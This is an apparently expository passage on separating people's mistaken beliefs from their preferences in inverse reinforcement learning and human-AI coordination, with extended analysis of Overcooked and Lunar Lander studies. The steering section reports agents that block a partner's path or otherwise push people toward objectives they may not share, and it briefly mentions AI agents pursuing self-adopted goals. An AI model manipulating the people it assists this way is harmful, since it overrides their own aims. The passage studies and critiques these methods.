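1. Each training task i gets its own values Qᵢ, since each has its own reward. All the tasks share one set of beliefs T.
2. The soft Bellman error δᵢ(s, a) is the difference between Qᵢ(s, a) and the value that the soft Bellman equation gives for it under T. If the error is zero everywhere, Qᵢ contains exactly the values that someone with beliefs T would have.
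3. The goal is to find the values and beliefs that make the observed actions most likely, subject to the constraint that every δᵢ(s, a) is zero.
4. To make this practical, the method replaces the constraint with a penalty and uses gradient descent to minimise

cost = −Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ / 2) · Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum covers the observed actions and rewards values that predict them. The second covers all states and actions and penalises values that are inconsistent with the beliefs. The constant ρ sets the weight of the second sum. Without the penalty, the values could fit the behaviour perfectly with any T.

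When positions and speeds vary continuously, the method can't add up the errors over every state. It instead checks a sample of states reached by random play, and assumes the person expects a single definite outcome from each action.

The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it hard to control. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the AI assistant instead tracks a mental state that can change whenever the person sees something or receives help.

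### Why one training task is not enough

The one-press game shows that the person doesn't expect the left button to lead to the left cell, but they might think it leads to the right cell or does nothing. A second task with the reward on the right can distinguish these beliefs. If the person now presses left 88% of the time, they believe that the left button leads to the right cell.

With only one task, the agent can also attribute absurd beliefs to the person. Reddy and colleagues warn that it may conclude that the person expects to reach the target immediately, whatever they do. Strictly, that belief would make all actions equally good, so it would predict random choices. A slightly different belief fits much better, namely that whichever action the person usually takes leads straight to the target and the others don't. This resembles the greedy pair, with beliefs in place of rewards. When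 the target moves and the person's actions change, the same beliefs have to explain both sets of actions, which rules out most of these solutions.

Their other remedy is called the action-intent prior. It assumes that the person may be wrong about which action does what, but not about what is possible:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) · f(a_int | s, a)

The sum runs over the real actions a_int, and f is the probability that the person meant a_int when they chose a. This formula can describe someone who confuses two buttons, but not someone who expects to jump across the room.

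The prior could also exclude the correct explanation. Suppose the partner in the kitchen underestimates the walk because they think each keypress moves them two tiles. No real action does that, so an agent with this prior could not represent this version of explanation A, however many tasks it observed.

### Simulated people with false beliefs

The first tests used a seven-by-seven grid in which any cell could be the target. One simulated person had the four direction buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. For another, the mix-up varied across the grid, so "left" might move them down in the top half and right in the bottom half.

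With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The consistent mix-up was much easier to learn than the one that changed from place to place. The action-intent prior could help with the consistent mix-up, but its effects on the changing one varied. These tests suit the prior, since the partner believed each confused button did what another button really does.

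In another simulation, a person used arrow keys to move a point to a target. The keys controlled acceleration, but the person believed that they controlled velocity and that inertia didn't exist, so the point swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The method correctly recovered both beliefs. It had only a few numbers to learn, and the designers had made sure that the person's actual beliefs were among the possibilities it considered.

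Reddy and colleagues then used IRL to infer rewards in the grid. The inferred rewards were accurate when IRL used the learned beliefs, but poor when it assumed, as standard IRL does, that the simulated person knew what the buttons did.

### Carrying out what the person intended

An agent that knows a person's beliefs can also help them without knowing their reward. Reddy and colleagues call their method internal-to-real dynamics transfer. The agent sees which action the person chose, works out what they expected it to do, and carries out the action that comes closest to doing that in reality:

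chosen action = the a that minimises KL( T(s′ | s, a_person) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

Minimising the KL divergence brings the real distribution of next states as close as possible to the one the person expects. If a person presses "right" expecting to move left, the agent moves them left. Hong, Levine and Dragan's agent steers people towards play that scores better, but this agent does what they seem to want.

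This help can correct how a person pursues a plan but not their choice of plan, because it takes their intention to be the next state they want to reach. If a planning fallacy makes a partner want to be closer to the tomatoes, the agent would help them get there. This help also requires the agent to intercept the person's inputs before they reach the machine, but in *Overcooked* the agent controls its own chef and can't replace the partner's keypresses.

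### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested this assistance on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan later used. The landing pad could be in any of nine places, which gave nine training tasks. After a short practice period, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some started with assistance and others without it, so that improvement over time would not favour either condition.

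The agent could only choose the player's beliefs about the game's physics from 100 random settings of seven parameters, including engine power and game speed. Game speed mattered most, and the learned speed was slower than the real one. This agrees with what Reddy and colleagues saw in the videos, where players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

For each participant, the agent used a model of beliefs learned from the unassisted rounds of earlier participants. A later check on each person's own unassisted rounds gave the same model. The players therefore seem to have shared an error, though choosing among 100 settings would miss small differences between them.

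With assistance, people landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. The test statistics were F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 for both. Participants also rated statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
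| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |

Without assistance, the game carried out every keypress exactly, but people mostly disagreed that it carried out what they intended. They agreed far more when the agent could replace their keypresses. The difference in agreement with "my actions were carried out" was not statistically significant.

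The results show the assistance worked, but they are weaker evidence that the agent had learned what people believed. The lander moved 30% more slowly on average with assistance, which might help any beginner. The study compared the assistance with no help, not with a simpler aid that only slowed the game down.

People may also have understood the physics but been unable to keep up. They made 18 actions per minute without assistance and 84 with it. Reddy and colleagues note that someone who knows the real dynamics perfectly might still plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought. The same assistance could help in both cases, but explaining how gravity works would help only the person with the false belief.

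### When the assumed reward is wrong

The method depends on knowing what the person wants in the training tasks. If the designer gets this wrong, the learned beliefs will absorb the person's real preferences, because the beliefs are the only part of the model left to fit to the person's behavior.

Suppose explanation B is true, each soup scores 2 points, and a round allows three tomato soups. The partner's taste for tomatoes adds 10 to the 6 points these soups score, so the partner acts as if the tomato plan were worth 16. The designer assumes the partner wants only points, so to explain the trips, the agent has to conclude that the partner expects to make eight tomato soups, which would score 16 points. The agent would then try to correct a belief the partner doesn't hold.

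More training kitchens may not expose the error. If the taste is worth the same amount for each soup, it adds 10/3 per soup, and the value of n tomato soups is

(2 + 10/3) · n = 2 · (8/3 · n)

The left side describes a partner who enjoys tomato soup, and the right side describes one who cares only about points but expects to make 8/3 times as many soups as they really can. The two sides are equal for every n, so we can't tell the two partners apart by varying how many soups a kitchen allows.

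If the taste adds a fixed 10 regardless of the number of soups, the agent has a better chance. In a kitchen that allows five tomato soups, the partner acts as if they expected ten. The ratio there is 2 instead of 8/3, so an agent that assumes a constant ratio would fit one of the kitchens badly, and the designer might notice. An agent that allowed any belief in any kitchen would fit both perfectly, and the designer would see no sign of a problem.

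The *Lunar Lander* result could be wrong in the same way. The assumed reward penalises speed as well as crashing. A player who enjoyed coming down fast might behave like someone who thought the game was slower than it is, and the agent would then slow them down against their wishes. This is unlikely, because players said in a questionnaire that the assisted game was closer to what they intended and that they enjoyed it more (5.92 out of 7, compared with 3.92). Their answers are independent evidence because the agent didn't use them to learn the players' beliefs.

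### Learning beliefs and rewards together

An agent could try to learn the reward and the beliefs together instead of assuming a reward. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can do this in principle, but that learning both usually makes the right beliefs too difficult to learn in practice. In the grid, they also tested a variant of an earlier algorithm that learns both, and it inferred better rewards than chance but much worse ones than their own method. They connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

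Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, without some restriction, the learner can't tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. It can account for an observed action either by assigning a higher reward to what follows or by assuming that the person is more optimistic about where the action leads.

Their restriction is a prior that favours accurate beliefs. The learner maximises the average of

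log π(a | s) + λ · log T(s′ | s, a)

over the recorded steps, where s′ is what really happened next. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs together predict the person's actions. The second measures how well the person's supposed beliefs predict real events. The designer chooses λ, which expresses how accurate they think the person's beliefs are. Wei and colleagues say that the prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent".

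In the running example, this prior leads the agent to explanation B even if λ is tiny. Every combination of an overestimate and a taste that adds up to 10 predicts the trips equally well, so the first term is the same for all of them. The second term is highest when the partner's beliefs are correct. The agent therefore attributes the whole deviation to a taste worth 10, if its reward function can represent one.

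Wei and colleagues mainly wanted policies that perform well after learning from limited data, and the prior helps with this. With a large λ, the learner plans for the worst plausible dynamics in situations the data doesn't cover, so it doesn't rely on optimistic guesses. The method did better than others on simulated robots, but that is little evidence of whether it would recover a person's mistaken beliefs.

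Another option is to ask people to choose between short fragments of behaviour, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) does. The method assumes that a person scores a fragment by its rewards plus how promising its last state looks to them. False beliefs about what happens later affect only how promising that state looks. In simulations, the method recovered the same reward from two people with the same goals but different beliefs. It depends on real people scoring fragments this way.

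A learner that can change the environment still needs an assumption about the partner's beliefs. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses a series of dynamics and watches an expert act under each. The expert is assumed to behave optimally every time, which rules out false beliefs about the dynamics.

### Beliefs in economic models

Economists face the same trade-off in dynamic discrete choice models. These models describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options, such as taking a job this year or not, where each choice has later consequences. A person's behaviour depends on their reward, their discount factor γ and their beliefs about what each choice leads to.

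A simple case shows how these can substitute for each other. A prize worth r arrives in two steps, and the person thinks it will arrive with probability p. It is worth γ² · p · r to them now:

| Person | Prize's worth (r) | Believed probability (p) | Discount factor (γ) | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.05 |
| Impatient | 10 | 1 | 0.64 | About 4.1 |
| Less interested | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.05 |

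All three would make nearly the same choices. With 10 states and six actions, Rawat and Rust count 651 unknowns in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but a policy provides only 50 numbers from which to infer them.

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Economists can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. They often assume a value for the discount factor too. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that it can be inferred from choices, but the proof requires rational expectations and restrictions on the rewards. Even IRL methods that don't explicitly model beliefs assume rational expectations, since they treat the recorded outcomes as the ones the person expected.

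Inferring the reward also requires an assumption, commonly that the reward for one "anchor" action is known in every state. A study of people reading serial fiction, for example, set the reward for leaving to zero. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still predict every choice perfectly with false rewards, but its predictions may fail when the environment changes. Some predictions are safe because they are the same for every combination that fits the observed choices.

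Like Reddy and colleagues, economists can assume a reward and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The researchers also restricted the form the beliefs could take, which let them infer from the servers' choices of direction how the servers thought each serve affected their chances of winning. The researchers concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' suboptimal play. The assumed reward is easier to defend here than in most settings, since professionals have strong reasons to win.

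*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) applies a similar idea to laboratory experiments in which people chose between two cages. It estimates the probability each person assigned to each cage. Nobody observed these probabilities directly, so the estimates rely on an assumed formula for how people turn probabilities into choices.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, proved that both preferences and beliefs can sometimes be recovered from the choices of people facing a deadline. The last choice reflects only the immediate reward, because there are no later consequences to misjudge. Earlier choices reflect the same reward plus what the person expects to follow. If preferences and beliefs stay constant, the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches reveals the beliefs. The proof also works when the final decision is missing from the data, as long as there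 are enough earlier periods.

Suppose an onion soup and a tomato soup are both ready in the kitchen, they score the same, and only one can be delivered before the deadline. A partner who likes tomato soup should still choose it, while one who merely underestimates the walk to the tomatoes has no reason to prefer either soup. But a partner who wrongly thinks that tomato soup scores double would also choose it, so this test works only for mistaken beliefs about what happens later.

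An and colleagues also have to assume a value for the discount factor and a distribution for the random part of people's choices, and they rule out learning. For problems with no deadline, they need another state variable that changes in a known way. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), this amounts to assuming that people have correct beliefs about that variable.

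They applied the method to American women's decisions about whether to work. People with low household incomes appeared too optimistic that their income would rise, and those with high incomes too worried that it would fall. When they simulated women with accurate beliefs, those with low or medium incomes worked more and those with high incomes worked less. A model that assumed rational expectations would have had to attribute these patterns to preferences.

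Beliefs about other players raise the same difficulty. The survey describes a study that found biased beliefs at Burger King. When the researchers assumed unbiased beliefs, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition. Similarly, a partner in the kitchen who expects the agent to fetch tomatoes could appear to care less about the score than they do.

All these methods assume that people choose well given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that there is still relatively little work on telling whether people fall short because they can't find the best plan or because their beliefs are irrational.

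### Predicting an agent whose world model is unknown

Even if an observer knows exactly what someone wants, uncertainty about their beliefs limits how well the observer can predict what they will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate these limits for AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility between 0 and 1 according to some internal world model, and that it is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

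In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments. The researchers then want to know what it would do for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. Two of every five patients already have that level. The table gives the number of patients each treatment helps:

| Treatment | Patients already at that level | All patients on the drug, world model 1 | All patients on the drug, world model 2 |
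|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both world models fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to different treatment choices once every patient takes the drug. They predict different responses from the other three patients at the new level, and the observer has no evidence yet about those responses.

Bellot and colleagues measure the agent's preference by the difference in utility it expects from the two treatments. Across the world models that fit the data, treatment 1 could be up to 0.4 worse than treatment 0 or up to 0.8 better. The observations narrow the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1, but don't rule out either choice. In other cases the range lies entirely on one side of zero, so the observer can be sure the agent won't choose the worse option. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range further,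 as long as the agent is grounded in each of them.

If the agent knows that something has changed, but the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks it has changed, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out. The range is also wider when the agent's beliefs are only approximately right. If the probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, treatment 1 could be anywhere from 0.55 worse to 0.88 better.

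These limits probably understate the difficulty of predicting a human partner. A partner with a planning fallacy isn't grounded even in the kitchen where the agent has watched them. They may also want something other than the score, a possibility Bellot and colleagues consider for AI agents that have adopted their own goal. If that goal is closely tied to the observed score, the score still gives some information. In the medical example, if the AI has a 90% chance of counting a patient as healthy when the test result is healthy, treatment 1 is at most 0.64 worse and at most 0.82 better. If nothing is known about how the goal relates to the score, the range is again −1 to 1.

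## Treating every deviation as a hidden reward

An agent could also adapt to a partner's deviations without working out their cause. Whether the partner has misjudged the walk to the tomatoes or simply likes tomato soup, the agent can treat the cause as a reward it can't see and learn to work with the resulting behaviour. Yu and colleagues built a training method on this idea, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). The designer invents many hidden rewards, trains a simulated partner on each one, and lets the agent practise with all of them. HSP uses no recordings of people, and the agent never has to infer anyone's reward.

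### Why an agent spoils the tomato soup

HSP changes one step of an earlier method, fictitious co-play (FCP), from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Two agents that train only with each other settle on habits that outsiders don't share, so FCP trains several pairs separately. It puts one partner from each pair into a pool, along with two earlier, less skilled versions of that partner. A new agent then practises with partners drawn at random from the pool and has to work out during play what sort of partner it has.

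Every partner in this pool is trying to maximise the game's score, even if some do it badly. When Yu and colleagues ran FCP in Distant Tomato, the kitchen where onion soup is always the better choice, all the partners in the pool ended up making only onion soup, so the new agent learned to do the same. When a person collected tomatoes, the agent ignored them and added onions to the same pot, and the mixed soup earned nothing. A larger pool of the same kind would hardly have helped, since tomato soup is a worse way to earn points.

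Experiments can hide this weakness by giving people the same goal as the simulated partners. In the original FCP study, the 114 participants earned $0.10 for each dish they served.

### A game with two rewards

Yu and colleagues describe the situation as a hidden-utility Markov game. It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but two reward functions. The agent's policy π_a maximises the task reward R_t. The partner's policy π_w maximises a hidden reward R_w, which only the partner can see. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own:

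J(π_a, π_w | R_t) ≥ J(π_a′, π_w | R_t) for every π_a′

J(π_a, π_w | R_w) ≥ J(π_a, π_w′ | R_w) for every π_w′

where J is the total discounted reward that the pair earns on average.

Suppose the partner in the running example has a taste for tomatoes worth 10. Making tomato soup together is an equilibrium, because whoever switched to onions alone would produce a mixed soup worth 0. Making onion soup together is also an equilibrium for the same reason, so a hidden reward doesn't always determine what the partner does.

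Lemma 5.1 of the paper shows that for every policy π, there is a hidden reward R_w for which the game has an equilibrium where the partner plays π. To prove this, Yu and colleagues give the agent the policy that earns the most task reward alongside π. They then treat the agent as part of the environment, which leaves a problem with one decision-maker, and construct a reward that makes π Boltzmann-rational in it. Their formula for this reward is equivalent to the one from Cao and colleagues, so every policy has infinitely many hidden rewards.

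Armstrong and Mindermann say that much the same fact makes it hard to infer what people want. It is useful to Yu and colleagues, because a designer who only needs to generate varied partners can give them all the same planner and vary the reward.

They also prove that some distribution over hidden rewards would prepare an agent almost perfectly for real people, as long as those people play fixed policies. But the proof builds this distribution from the true distribution of human policies, which nobody knows. It shows that hidden rewards can express enough variety, but not which rewards a designer should pick.

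### From game events to a pool of partners

The space of all possible rewards is far too large to search, so HSP considers only weighted sums of game events:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records whether an event has just happened, and its weight w is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. In Distant Tomato, the designers allowed these weights:

| Event | Possible weights |
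|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0, 5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10, 20 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −5, 0, 5 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that leaves the soup worth something | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that doesn't lower the soup's best possible price | −10, 0, 10 |
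| Adding an ingredient that makes the soup worthless | 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| Earning points in the game (multiplier) | 0, 1 |

These choices allow 34,992 combinations. HSP draws 36 of them at random and trains a partner for each, alongside a teammate that maximises the game's score.

Many weightings lead to the same behaviour, so HSP then keeps only 18 of the 36 partners. It starts with one at random and repeatedly adds the partner that most increases

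ED(S) = Σ over pairs i, j in S, Σ over events k, of c_k · |EC_k(i) − EC_k(j)|

where EC_k(i) is how often event k happens in an average game with partner i, and c_k puts common and rare events on the same scale. Another 18 partners join the pool from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), a variant of FCP that encourages variety but still has every partner maximise the score.

Finally, the adaptive agent trains for 100 million timesteps with partners drawn at random from these 36. Its network has a memory of the game so far, so the agent can recognise what kind of partner it has. It maximises the game's score, plus some temporary bonuses that speed up learning.

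Removing duplicate partners raised the agent's scores. In Counter Circuit, a ring-shaped kitchen around a long table, the agent scored about 107 with simulated people. When Yu and colleagues kept all 36 hidden-reward partners, it scored 80 or 89, depending on which chef it played. When they replaced the MEP partners with more hidden-reward ones, the scores fell less, to 94 and 100.

### Results with simulated and real partners

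Yu and colleagues compared HSP with FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, which trains its partners to play differently from each other. Each method had a pool of 36 partners.

Yu and colleagues first tested with the models that Carroll and colleagues had trained to imitate recorded players. These models can only make onion soup. HSP did slightly better than the others in one kitchen and about as well as MEP in two more. Yu and colleagues give this test little weight because the models reproduced only a narrow part of the recorded players' behavior.

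The differences were much larger with scripted partners. In Distant Tomato, one script only put tomatoes in pots. HSP scored 278 with it, while the other agents scored between 16 and 23. With a script that spent half its time delivering soup, HSP scored 235 and the others between 165 and 180. HSP's training pool included none of the scripts, but it did include partners that favored tomatoes, because the designers' list of events covered tomatoes.

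For the human study, Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played *Overcooked*. The volunteers first played freely with the four agents and ranked them by how much they helped. They then played 24 games each, with instructions to score as high as possible. The table gives the average scores from these games, over both chefs' positions:

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
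|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |

HSP's advantage in Counter Circuit was about one extra soup per game. HSP passed onions across the table there more often than the other agents, and in Many Orders it used a middle pot that the others mostly ignored. In the free-play rankings, people preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher.

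HSP was meant to fix the problem in the Distant Tomato kitchen, yet its average score there was the lowest of the four agents. The gap is small compared with the variation between games, so it may be chance. People still preferred HSP to the other agents in this kitchen. It was the only agent that added tomatoes to pots of tomatoes, on average 1.4 times per game, and it put onions in such pots about half as often as the others did.

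A possible explanation is that people gave in to the agents that would only make onion soup, which is the better soup, while HSP went along when people made tomato soup. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that players may adapt to an agent when they want a high score, and they treat people's opinions as the more fundamental measure. That seems right for a player who likes tomatoes, but a player who wanted points and misjudged the walk might have been better off with an agent that would only make onion soup.

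The tomato result also depended partly on hand-written bonuses. During training in this kitchen, an agent got 10 extra points for fetching a tomato when a pot of tomatoes needed one, and lost 15 for starting a tomato soup itself. In the other kitchens, all such bonuses shrank to zero by the end of training, but here they only halved. The other three agents apparently had the same bonuses and still never added a tomato, so practice with varied partners was necessary. It isn't clear whether that practice would have been enough without the bonuses.

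### Later partner pools

Researchers have since used hidden rewards to test agents as well as to train them. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses them to build a set of simulated test partners. It changes the earlier method by also giving every partner the game's own reward, so that none sabotages the team, and by letting at most three events carry a weight. When selecting partners, it favours those who need different kinds of teammate, because two partners can behave differently and still call for the same response.

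Wang and colleagues compared these simulated test partners with 145 people, who each played in two kitchens. Among five methods, HSP ranked third with people in Coordination Ring and first in Counter Circuit. With the simulated partners, it ranked second and first, respectively. The two sets of rankings agreed closely, but five methods is a small sample. HSP may also have an advantage with partners built in nearly the same way as the ones it trained with.

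A more recent comparison gives a stronger reason for doubt. The agent in *CooT* learns from recordings of teammates that had each trained to work with one of HSP's hidden-reward partners. It sees up to five earlier games with its current partner and predicts what that partner's ideal teammate would do next. In the human study, 36 people played eight rounds with each of four agents in Coordination Ring:

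| Agent | Score with simulated hidden-reward partners | Score with people | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 8 |
| Imitation of the ideal teammates | 26.2 | 51.0 | 5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 5 |

Of the four, HSP scored highest with simulated partners, though not clearly above CooT and MEP, and lowest with people. At least in this kitchen, a high score with partners who have invented rewards was a poor predictor of a high score with people. The pool of training partners probably doesn't explain HSP's low score with people, since CooT learned from the same pool. How the agent uses its experience of a partner seems to matter more.

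Few other recent studies help show how well HSP works with people. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people delivered more dishes with agents trained on varied behavioural rewards than with ordinary self-play agents, the only comparison, in all but one kitchen. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) used partners with varied preferences to test a new method, TALENTS. A later study of the same method, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), paired people with TALENTS and two other agents, neither of them HSP. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses five earlier methods as baselines, but HSP is not among them.

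### Preferences the pool leaves out

The lemma applies to any fixed policy, but the pool is limited to preferences that its event list can express. Each event is worth the same every time it happens, so no partner in the pool can want one tomato soup for variety and then go back to onions. The list for Distant Tomato has no entry for walking less or for staying out of the agent's way, and it never penalizes taking a tomato from the dispenser. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events requires knowledge of the game, and Wang and colleagues add that the relevant events are hard to list exhaustively.

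Real partners also adapt. Someone who gives up on tomatoes after the agent has spoiled three soups is responding to what happened earlier, rather than following a fixed rule based on the kitchen's current state, so the lemma doesn't cover them. Yu and colleagues defer partners who reason about the agent to later work. CooT can at least recover from a sudden change. When its simulated partner switched preferences, for example from standing still to avoiding dishes, CooT needed one to six games to return to its usual score with the new partner.

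### Working around a preference

Even a perfect pool would not tell the agent why its partner fetches tomatoes. In training, the agent looks for the policy π_a that maximises

average of J(π_a, π_w | R_t) over the partners in the pool

The partner's reward R_w doesn't appear here because it affects the score only through the partner's behaviour, π_w. If one partner has a planning fallacy and another has a taste for tomatoes, but both make the same moves in every situation, the same response is best for both. Practice with the second partner therefore prepares the agent for the first. This is why HSP can be good enough for coordination without separating bias from preference. Yu and colleagues also train a separate agent for each kitchen, so no agent has to predict what its partner would do in a kitchen where the tomatoes were closer.

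The agent respects a preference only when that helps the score. If the partner hates handling onions, the agent learns to fetch the onions itself, because otherwise the pot stays empty. If the partner enjoys carrying dishes, the agent has no reason to leave any for them and will take a dish whenever it is nearer. In the running example, the agent fetches tomatoes because the alternative is a mixed soup worth 0. But if the partner stops insisting on tomatoes once there is an onion in the pot, the agent can raise the score by putting an onion in first, which leaves a partner who likes tomatoes worse off.

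Explaining every deviation with a hidden reward also treats mistakes as preferences, as with the greedy pair. Someone who doesn't know that mixed soup is worthless may keep ruining soups, and the closest partner in HSP's pool is one who gets a reward of 10 points for ruining them. The agent can respond sensibly to both, for instance by finishing a pot before the partner reaches it, but explaining the rule would help only the person who didn't know it.

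An agent deciding whether to correct its partner needs to know what the correction is worth to the partner, which HSP does not estimate. The hidden reward, taken literally, cannot fill this gap. HSP defines the partner's behaviour as the best response to the agent under that reward, so the agent would never find a mistake to correct. Maximising the task reward leads to the opposite error, in which the agent corrects partners who have made no mistake. Suppose the game had a button that showed the partner how long the last tomato soup took. An HSP agent would learn to press it whenever doing so tended to bring the partner back to onions, whether the partner had misjudged the walk or had only felt pressed to give up the soup they liked.

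## Steering a partner on a wrong diagnosis

Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains an agent to adapt to its partner's behaviour, whereas Hong, Levine and Dragan train agents to change it. Testing different kinds of influence on real people could be unsafe, and good simulators of people are hard to build, so these agents learn from recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*.

### Learning to steer from recordings

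The method is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games and can't try anything out. Such an agent easily overrates actions that nobody in the recordings took, because it never sees them go wrong. Hong, Levine and Dragan therefore use conservative Q-learning, which chooses the values Q that minimise

average of (Q(s, a) − target)² + α · average of [log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a)]

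The target is the reward that followed the recorded action a, plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second part of the formula lowers the values of all actions, mostly the highest ones, and raises the value of the action the player took. The constant α sets how cautious the agent is.

The agent can still combine pieces of different games into new behavior. Suppose one player puts a plate on a counter by mistake, and nobody uses it. In another recording, someone finds a plate in the same place and delivers a soup ten steps later for 40 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, having the plate there is worth 40 · 0.99¹⁰, or about 36 points. The target passes this value back to putting the plate down, so the agent learns to leave plates for its partner, although no player in the recordings did so deliberately.

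A second version of the agent also estimates the partner's current strategy. One network summarises the last four states in eight numbers, z, and another uses z to predict which of the six actions the partner will take. A penalty keeps each estimate close to the previous one. The agent's values depend on z as well as the state, so it can steer a partner who is heading for the onions and leave one heading for the tomatoes alone. But z only summarises what the partner does, so it can't distinguish a planning fallacy from a preference for tomatoes.

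### Tests with people

The first experiment tested whether an agent could find new ways of influencing people. Its training data included 20 games of 1,200 timesteps under the ordinary rules. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player didn't know about it. Hong, Levine and Dragan then tested the agent on the ordinary game and on two altered versions:

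- Asymmetric Advantages (Human Deliver): a soup earns double if the human partner delivers it.
- Forced Coordination (Tomato Bonus): a soup made only of tomatoes earns double.

They compared it with an agent that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated only the ten highest-scoring ones, and one trained by fictitious co-play. Ten people took part, and each agent played 30 games of 400 timesteps in each kitchen. The offline agent had the highest average score in every task. In one Human Deliver game, it put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup.

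The second experiment tested whether the agent could change a person's strategy. It used the ring-shaped Counter Circuit and a more open form of Asymmetric Advantages, because players can block each other's way in both kitchens. All-tomato soups again earned double. Hong, Levine and Dragan recorded 20 games in each kitchen, and the same ten people took part in the tests, again with 30 games per agent.

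The agent that estimated z scored highest, followed by an offline agent that used the recent history without summarising it as a strategy. Both did much better than plain imitation and an offline agent that saw only the current state. The agent that estimated z also did much better than an adapted version of LILI, an earlier method for modelling a partner's strategy. In one game, the agent that estimated z blocked the way to the onions until its partner turned towards the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

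Hong, Levine and Dragan give two reasons for thinking that people really changed their behaviour. The first is that the average score was much higher in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100, though some of this increase would probably happen with any partner, since the pots start out empty and people get used to the game. The second, stronger reason is that when they replaced the person with a script that always picked up onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the best agent wasn't simply better at cooking. However, this test can't rule out that the best agent was also better at cooperating with people who sometimes chose tomatoes anyway.

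### What counted as playing badly

Hong, Levine and Dragan describe their partners as suboptimal, but in the altered games this is mostly because the reward changed. In the ordinary game, tomato and onion soups earn the same and it doesn't matter who delivers them. Someone who keeps playing by those rules will do badly once tomato soups earn double, even if they have no cognitive bias.

What the players knew therefore matters. When recording games for the second experiment, Hong, Levine and Dragan told one player about the tomato bonus and the other only that some information was missing. In describing the tests with the ten participants, they don't specify whether the participants knew about the bonus. If the participants didn't know, they made onion trips because they lacked information that a sentence on the screen would have given them. If they did know, they might have been acting out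 of habit, or might have liked making onion soup.

The experiments show that an agent can learn to move people towards a reward they weren't pursuing, but not that it can correct a bias, because nothing in the training depends on whether the partner is making a mistake. The results from the ordinary game are somewhat closer to evidence of correcting a bias, since the players and the agent had the same stated goal. But Hong, Levine and Dragan attribute the room for improvement in that game to pairs dividing up the work badly, which can happen without either person being biased.

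Hong, Levine and Dragan acknowledge that an agent that doesn't know people's values can make them worse off by steering them towards the wrong objective. They call giving the agent proper uncertainty a crucial next step.

### The cost of each mistake

The running example shows what such uncertainty would change. The agent can steer the partner to onion soup or follow them and make tomato soup. Suppose steering always succeeds and we judge the result by the partner's own reward.

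| Explanation | Worth to the partner if the agent steers | Worth to the partner if the agent follows | Loss from the wrong choice |
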